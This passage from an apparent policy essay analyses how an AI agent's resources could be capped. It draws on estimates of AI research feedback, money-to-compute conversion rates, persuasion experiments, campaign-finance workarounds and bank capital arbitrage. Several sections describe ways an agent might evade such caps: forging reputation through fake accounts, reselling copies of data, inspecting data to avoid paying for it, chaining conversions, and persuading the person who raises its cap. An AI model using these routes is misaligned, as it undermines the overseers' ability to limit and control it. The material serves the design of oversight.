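Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better models could speed up the search for better algorithms enough to keep AI research accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimates, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If each point made research 15% more productive, that would add about 1% to research effort. They also estimate that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% better algorithms, so the feedback loop would be just strong enough to sustain itself.

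The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. That is a speed-up of about 9% per point, so a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of just under 0.6%, and successive improvements shrink. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

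This conclusion depends heavily on how quickly algorithms have been improving. The calculation assumes that their efficiency triples each year, but one estimate in the same paper is a tenfold annual rise. That would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a rapid and extended acceleration can't be ruled out.

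*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time needed to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Experiments and training runs that take weeks make that harder, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

Better models bring in revenue that buys more chips and data, and this loop could add to the one through algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues list five more elasticities they would need to test this, and they have little direct evidence on how capability affects output. Revenue at the leading laboratories has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still finance most of their spending, so their own earnings don't yet sustain this loop.

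### The conversions side by side

| Conversion | Rate | Delay | Loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money to compute | $2.74 to $4.50 per H100-hour in October 2026 | Short for a small order from an approved account | About 22% on immediate resale | Strong: market prices from EconoTimes and Asianet Newsable |
| Money to data | About $3,000 per book in a settlement, far less for a used copy | Short for a purchase, often months for a licence | Usually total, because the buyer can't resell | Thin: a few disclosed deals |
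| Compute to money | $500 grew to an average of $11,182 in the best simulated result | One simulated year | Unclear: model costs could take most of the gain | Weak for real customers: Vending Times and Futurism |
| Money to human research | About $2,500 per 1% gain in training speed | About 16 hours of work | High, because most ideas fail | One contest: The Decoder |
| Compute to research labour | Elasticity of 2.58 or about 0 | Unknown | Small or prohibitive, depending on the elasticity | Contradictory: Whitfill and Wu |
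| Better algorithms to better algorithms, through AI research | Just under 0.6% for each 1% | At least one model generation | About 40% per round | Very loose calibration: Cunningham and colleagues |

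## Trust, knowledge and money

People plainly turn money into influence over others and influence back into money, even though influence, unlike an hour of compute, has no quoted price. In *The Forms of Capital*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1986) distinguished economic capital (money and property) from cultural capital (such as education and skill) and social capital (connections a person can call on for help). He argued that people can turn money into the other two, but only with work and some loss.

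### Turning money into connections

Money can buy some things immediately, but a favour from a well-placed friend depends on a friendship that someone has already kept up for a long time, as if for its own sake. Delay is part of how such exchanges work. A dinner guest who hands over cash at the door has settled a bill, but if she returns the invitation three months later, both sides feel an obligation of no fixed size, which is roughly what Bourdieu means by gratitude. The giver also takes a risk, since the other side may turn out ungrateful and no court enforces that kind of debt. Skills are even harder to buy because nobody can acquire them on another person's behalf, which is why Bourdieu compares them to a suntan.

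Bourdieu believed that these exchanges follow a conservation law, in which the labour time stored in a form of capital plus the labour time spent converting it stays constant. If so, labour time could supply the weights for a joint cap. But he asserts the law without measuring anything, and it's doubtful that it would apply to software. Much of the labour in keeping up a connection is attention, such as remembering what someone cares about and answering promptly. A language model can do a fair amount of that for thousands of people at once, for the price of its compute, though the delay is harder to shorten.

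Connections also get easier to make as they accumulate. People seek out someone famous, so each hour that person spends socializing yields more. The first connections are therefore the hardest to make, whereas replacing data with compute gets harder at every step. A limit on influence would probably do the most good if it applied before an agent had built up many connections.

Bourdieu argued that disguised conversions lose more value than open ones, and that people accept the extra loss when the open routes are closed. Where laws restrict what parents can pass on directly as inheritance, he expected them to rely more on their children's education, which confers an advantage that passes for talent. This supports the complaint that a cap drives activity out of sight, though it also suggests that less of the value is transferred.

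### Paying for goodwill

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought trust extremely valuable because it saves people the trouble of checking each other's word. In *The Limits of Organization* (1974) he added that it's hard to buy, because a buyer who has to pay for trust already doubts what he is getting. For example, an assistant whose loyalty depends on a fee might switch to someone who pays more.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied what happens when money enters a relationship that had depended on goodwill. They recorded how many parents arrived late at ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four changed nothing.

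| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness climbed for about three weeks after the fine began and then settled at roughly twice its old level. It didn't come down when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and thought the centre might exclude their child. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they couldn't unlearn it. A more popular reading is that the fine turned a favour into a paid service, so parents stopped feeling guilty about being late.

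On either reading, the owners had exchanged goodwill for money and couldn't reverse the exchange. If each late arrival brought one fine, a centre collected about $45 a week, but it lost the parents' restraint about arriving late for at least four weeks after it stopped collecting. The fine was small, less than a babysitter's hourly wage, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large one might have kept everyone punctual. Four weeks is also a short time to look for recovery.

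### Selling knowledge and keeping it

Someone who sells information still has it after the sale. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why markets handle information badly. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has no need to pay. If the seller refuses inspection, the buyer may judge it by the average value of information of that kind. Suppose half the datasets on offer are worth 100 and half are worth nothing. A buyer who can't inspect them will pay at most 50, so an agent that sells a good dataset gets at most half its value.

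An agent buying information can exploit the same paradox. If a seller lets it inspect a file before paying, it may be able to keep everything it reads without spending any money that would count toward a spending cap.

Simple exchange models assume that an agent gives something up, so they miscount sales of knowledge. If the agent sells a copy of a dataset for 50 money, it gains the money and keeps the data. Its weighted total rises under any positive weights, so no joint cap would hold if the agent could repeat the sale forever. In practice, buyers are limited. If 20 customers would each pay 50, and the overseer counts the dataset at the price of one copy, the agent's total rises from 50 to 1,050 after all 20 sales. The overseer should instead count the dataset at 1,000, the amount the agent could still earn by selling it, and lower that figure by 50 after each sale.

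The number of paying customers for data depends a good deal on the law. Arrow points out that, without legal protection, any buyer can reproduce the information at almost no cost. The first customer could then undersell the original owner, whose second sale might bring in very little. Strong property rights would let an agent that has data make more money from it. They wouldn't help an overseer who caps data, because an agent that sells a dataset to get under the cap may still have a copy.

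### What a good name is worth

Reputation is the usual way around the inspection problem, and Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured its value with a randomised experiment. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on the auction site eBay, where he had a net score of over 2,000 positive ratings and one negative rating. He put together 200 matched pairs of lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established name and the other to one of seven new identities. He sold 63% of the lots listed under his established name and 56% of those listed under the new identities. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his established name, although the 95% interval runs from about −1% to 19%. The premium is about a dollar on a lot at the average starting price of $13.

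An honest sale leaves the seller's reputation intact, so reputation acts as a catalyst, but a dishonest seller can use it up. Because eBay buyers normally paid before the seller shipped anything, a trusted seller could take $15 each for 100 lots and send nothing. That would bring in $1,500, as much as the reputation premium on more than 1,200 honest sales.

Trust was slow to build on eBay. The most successful new identity collected 17 positive ratings from 50 listings in twelve weeks, and at that pace it would have needed 27 years to reach 2,000. Swanson himself listed items much faster, at dozens a week. The ratings that the new identities gained during the experiment didn't measurably narrow the gap.

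In a second experiment, with 35 pairs of lots, Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new sellers one or two complaints that goods weren't as described. They expected buyers to pay less, but found no effect. Buyers arguably should have cared. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5% of sales left the buyer dissatisfied or indifferent if the seller had one earlier blemish, against 0.7% if the seller had none. The researchers also cite a study of coin auctions in which a third negative rating cut the price by 11%, so 35 pairs may have been too few to detect an effect. In any case, sellers could register again as newcomers, which limited how much a bad record could hurt them.

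Sellers can also forge trust. The researchers planted their complaints by buying lots from their own sellers through fictitious accounts. An agent could plant praise in the same way, and each rating would cost little beyond postage and fees because the agent would be paying itself. eBay counted each user only once, so a score of 2,000 would take 2,000 accounts. How hard it is to forge a reputation therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to open an account.

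### Persuasion as a source of money

An agent with plenty of compute could try to persuade people to give it money without first building a reputation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of persuasion with real donations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants chatted by text for a median of ten minutes and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the model raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence. The study had 2,888 participants, and the difference is very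 unlikely to be due to chance.

This would have lost money as a business. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so the researchers paid £2 for ten minutes of someone's attention and got 21 pence in donations. The model's text cost much less. If its replies were as long as in the team's other experiments, five of them come to about 2,000 tokens, or 20 cents at the $100 per million that the vending-machine test charges. A real agent would have to find people willing to listen for free and a cause they trusted, since these donations went to a famous charity and not to the persuader. However, the £1 bonus limited what the model could raise, and the firm's earlier donors had given more than £36 each on average.

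Three other experiments, on British policy questions, suggest how an overseer might limit an agent's persuasiveness. Elite debaters who had practised against the AI systems were still less persuasive than them, by 4.1 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The gap disappeared when the researchers held the AI to about 55 words a message and a minute and a half per reply. These limits cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up, so dishonesty didn't seem to reduce trust in a persuader much. However, limits on message length and speed don't limit the number of conversations, so a model only as persuasive as an elite debater can still talk to thousands of people at once.

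Influence gained this way also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the effect of AI on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the effect on donations was no longer detectable for either the model or the canvassers. An agent that wanted a loyal following would have to keep using compute to maintain it, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

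### Forbidding the exchange instead of capping the holding

The political philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a way to keep money from turning into power without capping money. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he observed that every society has "blocked exchanges", things that money may not buy. His examples include human beings, votes, officials' decisions, exemption from jury duty, and prizes. Walzer could accept one citizen being richer and another holding office, as long as neither used an advantage in one sphere of life to get ahead in another.

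A ban on an exchange appeals to an overseer because it requires no weights and no measure of influence. It can also break a growth loop. In the invented example of an agent that sold compute for more than it cost, forbidding the sale would end the growth without capping any resource the agent holds. A cloud provider that turns away a paying customer is already blocking an exchange in this sense.

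But an agent can chain conversions, so a ban is open to much the same objection as a cap. In that example, money bought more influence through compute than directly, so banning the direct purchase would not reduce the influence the agent could get. The overseer would also have to ban the exchange of compute for influence, and then any other route the agent found.

Votes are the standard real-world example. A post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians defends vote markets on the grounds that campaign contributions and political advertising also upset political equality. Many democratic theorists favor limiting that spending, and the post proposes a similar limit on how many votes anyone may buy. This is a fair point against relying only on the ban on buying votes. It is a weaker argument for lifting the ban, because a purchased vote is certain to have influence, whereas an advertisement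 may persuade nobody.

Walzer decides which exchanges to block largely by what a good means to the people who share it. Satz, in *Noxious Markets*, gives more weight to market failure, equality and people's access to particular goods. Her approach is probably the better guide for an overseer, who has to consider an exchange's consequences. It also helps to ask whether a good keeps its value when it is bought. Buying friendship largely fails even without a ban, because a hired friend isn't much of a friend, but a bought vote counts as much as a free one, so only the law prevents that exchange.

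Banning a trade rarely removes every seller, but it makes the conversion rate worse on the black market that remains, because neither side can go to court if the other cheats. Where ballots are secret, a vote buyer can't even check how the seller voted. The ban also pushes buyers towards legal substitutes. A candidate who may not hand out $200 can promise a $200 tax cut, which is worth about $50 to a voter who thinks it has a one in four chance of passing. A black market also makes it harder for overseers to observe the conversion rate, which they need in order to set the weights of a joint cap.

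Gifts are harder to stop because no single transaction contains the exchange. A Cato Institute review of the philosopher Michael Sandel's book *What Money Can't Buy* points out that people can often obtain through long, barter-like relationships what they can't buy with a payment. An overseer who inspects each payment would see a present in March and a favour in October, with nothing to connect them. The delay and the risk of ingratitude that Bourdieu described still apply, so gifts work poorly for an agent in a hurry. The agent must also remember who owes it what, which would be difficult if its operator cleared its memory after each task. An agent with a permanent memory and no deadline could use gifts much as people do.

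### Which direction to fear

Converting trust into money is a bigger concern than the reverse. Buying trust is slow and uncertain, unless the agent can forge it. Turning trust into money can take only an afternoon, as when a trusted eBay seller takes payment and ships nothing. An agent may also gain trust without trying to, just by doing its job well for a year, and that trust doesn't appear in any budget. An overseer who caps money should therefore limit how much other people can pay or lend the agent in advance, and be more careful about this as the agent's record improves.

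Whether the danger lies in selling or buying knowledge depends on which resource the overseer caps. If the overseer caps money, the danger is that the agent sells what it knows, since it keeps the knowledge and can sell it again. Under a cap on data, the danger is that the agent buys data, because nobody can reliably undo the purchase. Letting the agent inspect data before buying it deserves the same scrutiny, because the agent may learn as much that way without paying.

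Converting compute into influence is more worrying than converting influence into compute. Supporters might donate processor time, but an agent has to win them over first, whereas it can start persuading people as soon as it has compute and someone to talk to. The effect of persuasion fades within months, which is reassuring about elections a year away but much less so about decisions people make once, on the spot, such as donating or signing something. Raising the agent's own cap is one such decision, and the person who makes it is often someone the agent talks to every day.

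## Campaign finance limits and the routes round them

American law caps one of the ways people turn money into political influence. A donor may give a candidate for Congress or the presidency only a few thousand dollars, but may spend any amount on advertisements that praise the same candidate. Donors have had fifty years to find ways round the cap and have had to report much of what they did, so there is a fair record of how much money they redirected and how much less effective it was as a result.

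### A cap on giving but not on spending

Congress set the limits in 1974, after the Senate's Watergate committee described an apparent sale of a government policy. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan recounts it in her dissent in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). The Nixon administration had decided not to raise milk subsidies. Nixon then met dairy industry leaders and had his aides tell them to reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign. The leaders agreed, and the administration announced an increase.

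The 1974 law limited campaign spending and capped an individual's gifts at $1,000 per candidate per election. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court kept the contribution limits and struck down the spending limits. It reasoned that a large gift to a candidate can be payment for a favour, whereas the Constitution protects spending on one's own political speech. Spending that a donor arranges with the candidate counts as a contribution, because paying a campaign's bills is as useful to it as giving it cash. An individual may now give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election.

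Suppose a donor has $1 million and wants to help one candidate for president. He can give the candidate at most $7,000 directly, so he has to spend the other $993,000 another way or keep it.

### Soft money, issue advertising and super PACs

One early route round the limits was through the political parties. From the late 1970s the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the law, let parties pay for general activities such as voter registration partly with money raised outside the federal limits, known as soft money. The national parties raised nearly $500 million of it for the 2000 elections, and in 2002 Congress banned them from raising any more.

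Issue advertising was another route. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court had interpreted the rules on independent groups to cover only explicit appeals such as "vote for" or "defeat". The rules therefore didn't cover an advertisement that told viewers to phone Senator Smith and complain about his record, so donors could fund it without limit and often anonymously. *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (Issacharoff and Karlan, 1999) mentions a Florida group called Citizens for Preservation of Martin County that in fact favoured developers. The 2002 law stopped corporations and unions from paying for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election.

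Two rulings in 2010 made such disguises largely unnecessary. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on independent political speech. In *SpeechNow*, a federal appeals court ruled that the government can't limit gifts to groups that only spend independently of candidates. These groups are called super PACs, after the older political action committees (PACs), which give to candidates under strict limits. The donor can now give all $993,000 to a super PAC.

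A super PAC may not plan its advertisements with the candidate, but the FEC has allowed some other cooperation. When Texas Majority PAC asked about hiring people to canvass voters, the FEC answered in *AO 2024-01* (2024) that canvassing scripts and leaflets aren't coordinated expenditures. A group can therefore plan door-knocking with a campaign and pay for all of it, which is an in-kind contribution with no limit. Campaign Legal Center, a litigant challenging the opinion, cites reports in *New Lawsuit Challenges Illegal FEC Opinion That Greenlights Coordinated Spending on Canvassing* that Elon Musk's America PAC spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting Donald Trump in 2024, a substantial part of it on coordinated canvassing. In its complaint, Campaign Legal Center (2026) argues that the FEC conceded the payments were expenditures and then wrongly exempted them. JD Supra describes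 another FEC opinion, which let Senator Lindsey Graham's campaign raise money jointly with a super PAC as long as the two don't discuss the campaign's private plans.

### The Supreme Court on circumvention

A cap on one route may need a cap on another to protect it. Congress limited what parties could spend in coordination with their candidates, to between $65,300 and $130,600 for a House candidate and about $32 million for a presidential one. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld these limits because they stopped donors from using a party to pass a candidate more than they could legally give directly. On 30 June 2026 it overruled that decision by six votes to three and struck the limits down.

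Kagan's dissent describes the route this opens, using an imaginary presidential candidate called John Smith. Smith forms a joint fundraising committee with his national party and all 50 state parties. A donor then writes one cheque for $551,300, with $7,000 for Smith's campaign, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. The state parties pass their shares to the national party, often within a day or two. Under the old limits, the party could spend little of this on Smith's own bills. Now it can pay for his advertising, his pollster and his rent, so he can benefit from nearly 79 times the direct limit. However, the party limits apply per calendar year, so a donor who used them all for Smith could not give his party any more that year to support another candidate.

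The majority agreed that the government may prevent circumvention, but thought other rules prevented it well enough. If a donor instructs a party to spend his gift on a particular candidate, the law already counts it as a gift to that candidate. Parties and candidates must also publish what they receive and spend. The majority added that most states let parties coordinate freely with their nominees, and that no evidence of corruption had emerged in those states.

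Kagan replied that the donor doesn't need to give any instruction, because everyone involved knows where the money will go. The majority answered that a donor's expectation isn't corruption. American courts let the government limit contributions only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, not to limit influence in general. The party route may be harmless by that standard, but the $7,000 cap clearly no longer does much to limit how much of one person's money can benefit a candidate.

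### How much went by each route

In the table below, the total for presidential candidates comes from the FEC's *Statistical Summary of 21-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025), and the total for parties is the one the Supreme Court cites. The advertising totals come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Dark money on TV in the 2024 elections*.

| Route | Most that one donor may give | What the donor gives up | Amounts in the 2024 elections |
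|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate's campaign | $7,000 | Nothing | Presidential candidates raised $1.6 billion in 21 months |
| Parties, through a joint committee | $544,300 a year | The final say over which candidate benefits | Parties raised $2.7 billion |
| Independent advertising | No limit | Consultation with the candidate | Outside groups spent $2.23 billion on broadcast advertising |
| Canvassing planned with the campaign | No limit | The choice of other methods | An unknown part of America PAC's spending |
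| Non-profit groups | No limit | Elections can't be the group's main purpose | Groups that named no donors spent $277 million of the broadcast total |

The Supreme Court also cites a total of over $15.7 billion for all PACs, nearly six times what the parties raised. That comparison overstates the role of outside groups, because the PAC total includes ordinary PACs and platforms such as ActBlue and WinRed, which pass small donations on to candidates. For the previous midterms, the FEC's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2021-2022 Election Cycle* (2023) reports $3.8 billion for congressional candidates, $2.1 billion for parties and $9.3 billion for PACs.

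The AI industry put money into the 2026 midterms by several routes. Its super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. Other money went to state elections, where federal limits don't apply. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), Meta planned to put $65 million into two committees for state contests, while Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had conventional PACs that gave to candidates of both parties.

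Anthropic gave through non-profits. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave money to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Such a condition is weak if the recipient has other donors, because the restricted money can pay for lobbying and free the other donors' money for campaigns.

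One House primary in New York accounted for over a quarter of the $79 million. The spending centred on Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, while Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million. Bores's own campaign would have needed more than 2,100 donors giving the legal maximum to raise $15 million. He still lost, to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate who lost. A donor can therefore get round the contribution cap completely and still gain little influence.

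### The hydraulic argument

Issacharoff and Karlan compared political money to water, which "has to go somewhere". People spend money on politics because they care about the outcome and believe that spending helps. A cap on contributions changes neither, so Issacharoff and Karlan argued that the money would move to whatever the law left open. If Congress restricted candidates, donors would give to parties. If it restricted parties too, donors would turn to independent groups, and rich people could always buy a newspaper.

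They also argued that *Buckley* had created a peculiar market, in which candidates can spend without limit but each donor can give only a limited amount. To replace a gift of $1 million, a candidate needs 143 donors who each give $7,000. Candidates who cannot pay for their own campaigns therefore spend much of their time raising money. One congressman said that fundraising took up 80% of his time.

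Their main worry was that money, and the power that came with it, would move to single-issue groups. Unlike candidates and parties, these groups don't have to take positions on many issues or win broad support, so the shift could make politics more extreme and less accountable. The AI committees fit this prediction only in part. They care about a single issue, but the Los Angeles Times reports that Leading the Future planned to advertise on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant not mentioning AI. Voters would then have had little idea what its donors wanted.

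The argument is weakest in assuming that total political spending stays the same. A donor who can't give to a candidate may spend the money on something other than politics. According to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, outside spending rose from about $340 million in the 2008 elections to about $1 billion in 2012, after the courts had removed the limits on super PACs. If donors had already been spending all that money through other routes, opening a new one should mostly have diverted it from the old ones. Some of the increase probably came from growing interest in elections, but the old limits seem to have kept a good deal of money out.

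Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner looked for displacement in American states, whose laws differ widely. In *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization* (2015), they found that where the law let parties raise and spend freely, parties financed more of the campaigning and legislatures were less polarised. Where the law restricted parties, more of the money went through independent groups and ideological donors. This supports Issacharoff and Karlan's view of who gains power. However, states choose their own laws, and those with moderate politics might prefer strong parties. In an earlier study, La Raja and Schaffner found that state bans on corporate and union spending had little effect on election results. That could be because donors got round the bans, or because their spending had never affected results much.

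Some critics of the limits argue that if restrictions on parties drive money to independent groups, lifting those restrictions should bring it back, an idea known as reverse hydraulics. The Supreme Court's majority relied on a similar idea in 2026, when it complained that the limits had left parties weaker than outside groups. The effect will probably be modest for the largest donors. Even after the ruling, Andreessen could give through joint committees only about 2% of the $25 million he gave to Leading the Future.

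### Countries where limits did bind

Researchers have found clearer effects in countries that limit spending as well as contributions. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and colleagues studied Brazil's 2016 mayoral elections, the first after a new law capped candidates' spending. Towns where the most expensive campaign of 2012 had cost less than about 143,000 reais got a fixed cap, and towns just above that line got a cap about a quarter higher. This let the researchers compare similar towns with different caps. The stricter cap attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and fewer incumbents won re-election. It did not significantly improve education or health in the short run.

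In Colombia, the limit on a donor's contributions to a candidate rises in steps with the size of the electorate. Saad Gulzar, Miguel Rueda and Nelson Ruiz compared municipalities on either side of a step. Where the limit was looser, the winner's donors received more public contracts, worth more money, and those contracts were more likely to run over budget and miss their deadlines. The tighter limit therefore reduced something close to the exchange of money for favours that American law is supposed to prevent.

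Alexander Fouirnaies studied a much longer period, using data on more than 70,000 candidates for the British House of Commons between 1885 and 2019. Parliament changed the formula for spending limits several times, in ways that affected some constituencies and not others. When it allowed more spending, campaigns became more expensive, mainly because of advertising. Fewer candidates stood, elections became less competitive, and incumbents' advantage grew.

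All three studies compare looser limits with tighter ones, so they don't measure the effect of having no limit. Official accounts would also miss any spending that candidates hid. But hidden spending can't explain the changes in who won elections and who received contracts, because those outcomes should have stayed the same if candidates and donors had fully replaced the missing money by other means.

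The substitutes were also harder to use in these countries. Brazil's supreme court banned corporate donations in 2015, and Brazilian parties get free airtime and can't buy more. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and limits what outside groups may spend. American courts forbid most such measures, including some that set no cap. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) reports that the Court dismantled an Arizona scheme that gave public money to candidates with less funding.

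### What the detour costs

Since 2010, very rich American donors have been able to shift any amount that contribution limits block into independent election spending, but they get less value per dollar. Issacharoff and Karlan noted that many donors were reluctant to spend independently because it can annoy the candidate they mean to help and makes an enemy of the opponent. A super PAC can't ask the campaign which message it needs. It also pays more for airtime, because federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest rate in the weeks before an election.

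Nobody has a good estimate of how much influence the limits take from a donor overall. Suppose a dollar in a super PAC is worth half as much to the candidate as a dollar in the campaign's own account. Before the 2026 ruling, a donor's $1 million would then have been worth about $503,500 to the candidate. With the party route open, it would be worth about $776,000, if party money counts at full value. On these assumptions, the old limits took away about half of the donor's influence, and the Court restored more than half of what he had lost. The cap would therefore have some effect, but it would not hold a determined donor to $7,000.

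Moving the money to outside groups has also made it harder to trace. Candidates must name everyone who gives more than $200. The Wesleyan Media Project found that only 20% of the $2.23 billion that outside groups spent on broadcast advertising in 2024 came from groups that fully disclosed their donors.

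## Bank capital rules, leverage and derivatives

Campaign finance law caps each route for political money separately, but bank regulators use a joint cap. They multiply each of a bank's assets by an official risk weight, add up the results, and limit the total to a multiple of the bank's own capital. Banks have been finding ways around this cap since 1988, and researchers have measured several of these methods in detail.

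A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its shareholders, who bear losses before depositors and other lenders do. Leverage means using borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own money could buy. A bank with 4 dollars of capital and 96 dollars of debt can hold 100 dollars of assets. A 4% gain on those assets doubles the shareholders' money, and a 4% loss wipes it out. Any further loss falls on the lenders or on taxpayers, so shareholders may want more leverage than is good for everyone else. An agent could also use leverage to get around a cap on its money, so the cap has to come with a limit on its borrowing.

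### A joint cap with official weights

The Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now known as Basel I, set a common standard for international banks. Capital had to equal at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, and at least half of it had to be equity and published reserves. In the American version, as the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes it, cash and government bonds weigh nothing, securities issued by government agencies 20%, mortgages 50%, and company loans 100%. The cap is therefore

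0.2 × agency securities + 0.5 × mortgages + company loans ≤ capital/0.08

A bank can raise its limit by keeping profits or selling shares. Regulators intended this, because a bank that wants to take more risk has to put up more of its owners' money.

A 100-dollar mortgage book counts as 50 dollars, so it needs 4 dollars of capital. A 100-dollar loan to a company needs 8 dollars, whether the company is thriving or close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore earn more per dollar of capital by lending to weaker companies at higher interest rates. After a decade, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues in a Basel Committee working group reviewed the evidence on whether banks had weakened the rules' effect by moving to riskier assets with the same risk weight, or through capital arbitrage, which means restructuring a holding to cut the capital it requires without cutting its risk to match.

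In 2000, David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, catalogued the methods of arbitrage. In one, a bank sells $100 of company loans but promises to cover the first $10 of losses. American rules still required $8 of capital, because the bank had kept nearly all the risk. But if an outside company made the loans from the start and the bank gave it the same promise, the rules treated the promise as a $10 loan and required only 80 cents. Jones reported that the ten largest American banking groups had roughly $200 billion of non-mortgage securitised assets outstanding in early 1998, equal to about a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. He didn't think all of this was harmful, because where a weight was much too high for a safe loan, arbitrage kept banks in a business they would otherwise have left.

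### Mortgages that leave the balance sheet but not the bank

The largest attempt to get round the cap used companies called conduits. A bank set up a conduit to buy long-term assets such as mortgages, and the conduit paid for them by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that usually ran for 30 days or less. The bank promised to buy back the paper if the conduit couldn't sell more.

Regulators required banks to hold as much capital against a credit guarantee as against the assets themselves, because the guarantee covered losses on those assets. They required none against a liquidity guarantee, which was supposed to cover only a temporary shortage of buyers. A liquidity guarantee lapsed if the assets went into default, but banks defined default by slow-moving measures such as delinquency rates, so investors could nearly always collect their money before the guarantee lapsed.

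If the bank in the example moves its 100 dollars of mortgages into a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, its capital requirement falls from 4 dollars to zero. If the mortgages then lose 5 dollars, the bank still loses 5 dollars. It can use the same 4 dollars of capital to make another 100 dollars of mortgage loans and move those too. After ten rounds it has guaranteed 1,000 dollars of mortgages, and a 1% loss on them would be 10 dollars, more than twice its capital. Only the supply of willing investors limits the number of rounds, so this is in effect a growth loop in risk.

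Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, report that conduits' outstanding commercial paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had issued $92.7 billion, slightly more than the bank's core capital, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro's conduits had issued more than twice its core capital. In August 2007 investors began to refuse new paper, and by December the total had fallen to $833 billion.

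Losses fell almost entirely on the banks. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and none of the defaulted paper had a liquidity guarantee. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the institutions behind the conduits lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, while outside investors lost between $1.7 billion and $5.2 billion. These totals assume that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, because nobody published the actual rates. The evidence for the split between banks and investors is much stronger.

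Several comparisons suggest that banks set up conduits to avoid capital requirements. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees, but not of credit guarantees, which gave nearly the same protection without saving capital. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for any others, and their banks set up no conduits. Acharya and colleagues calculate that avoiding the 8% requirement saved a bank about 0.4% of the conduit's assets a year. The few banks that published figures earned about 0.1%, so their conduits would have lost money if the banks had held full capital against them.

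American regulators had a chance to close the gap after Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001. The growth of conduits stalled while accountants and regulators considered stricter rules. In 2004 the regulators set the capital charge for liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the normal charge, or 40 cents for the 100 dollars of mortgages, and growth resumed.

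### Borrowing a lower weight from AIG

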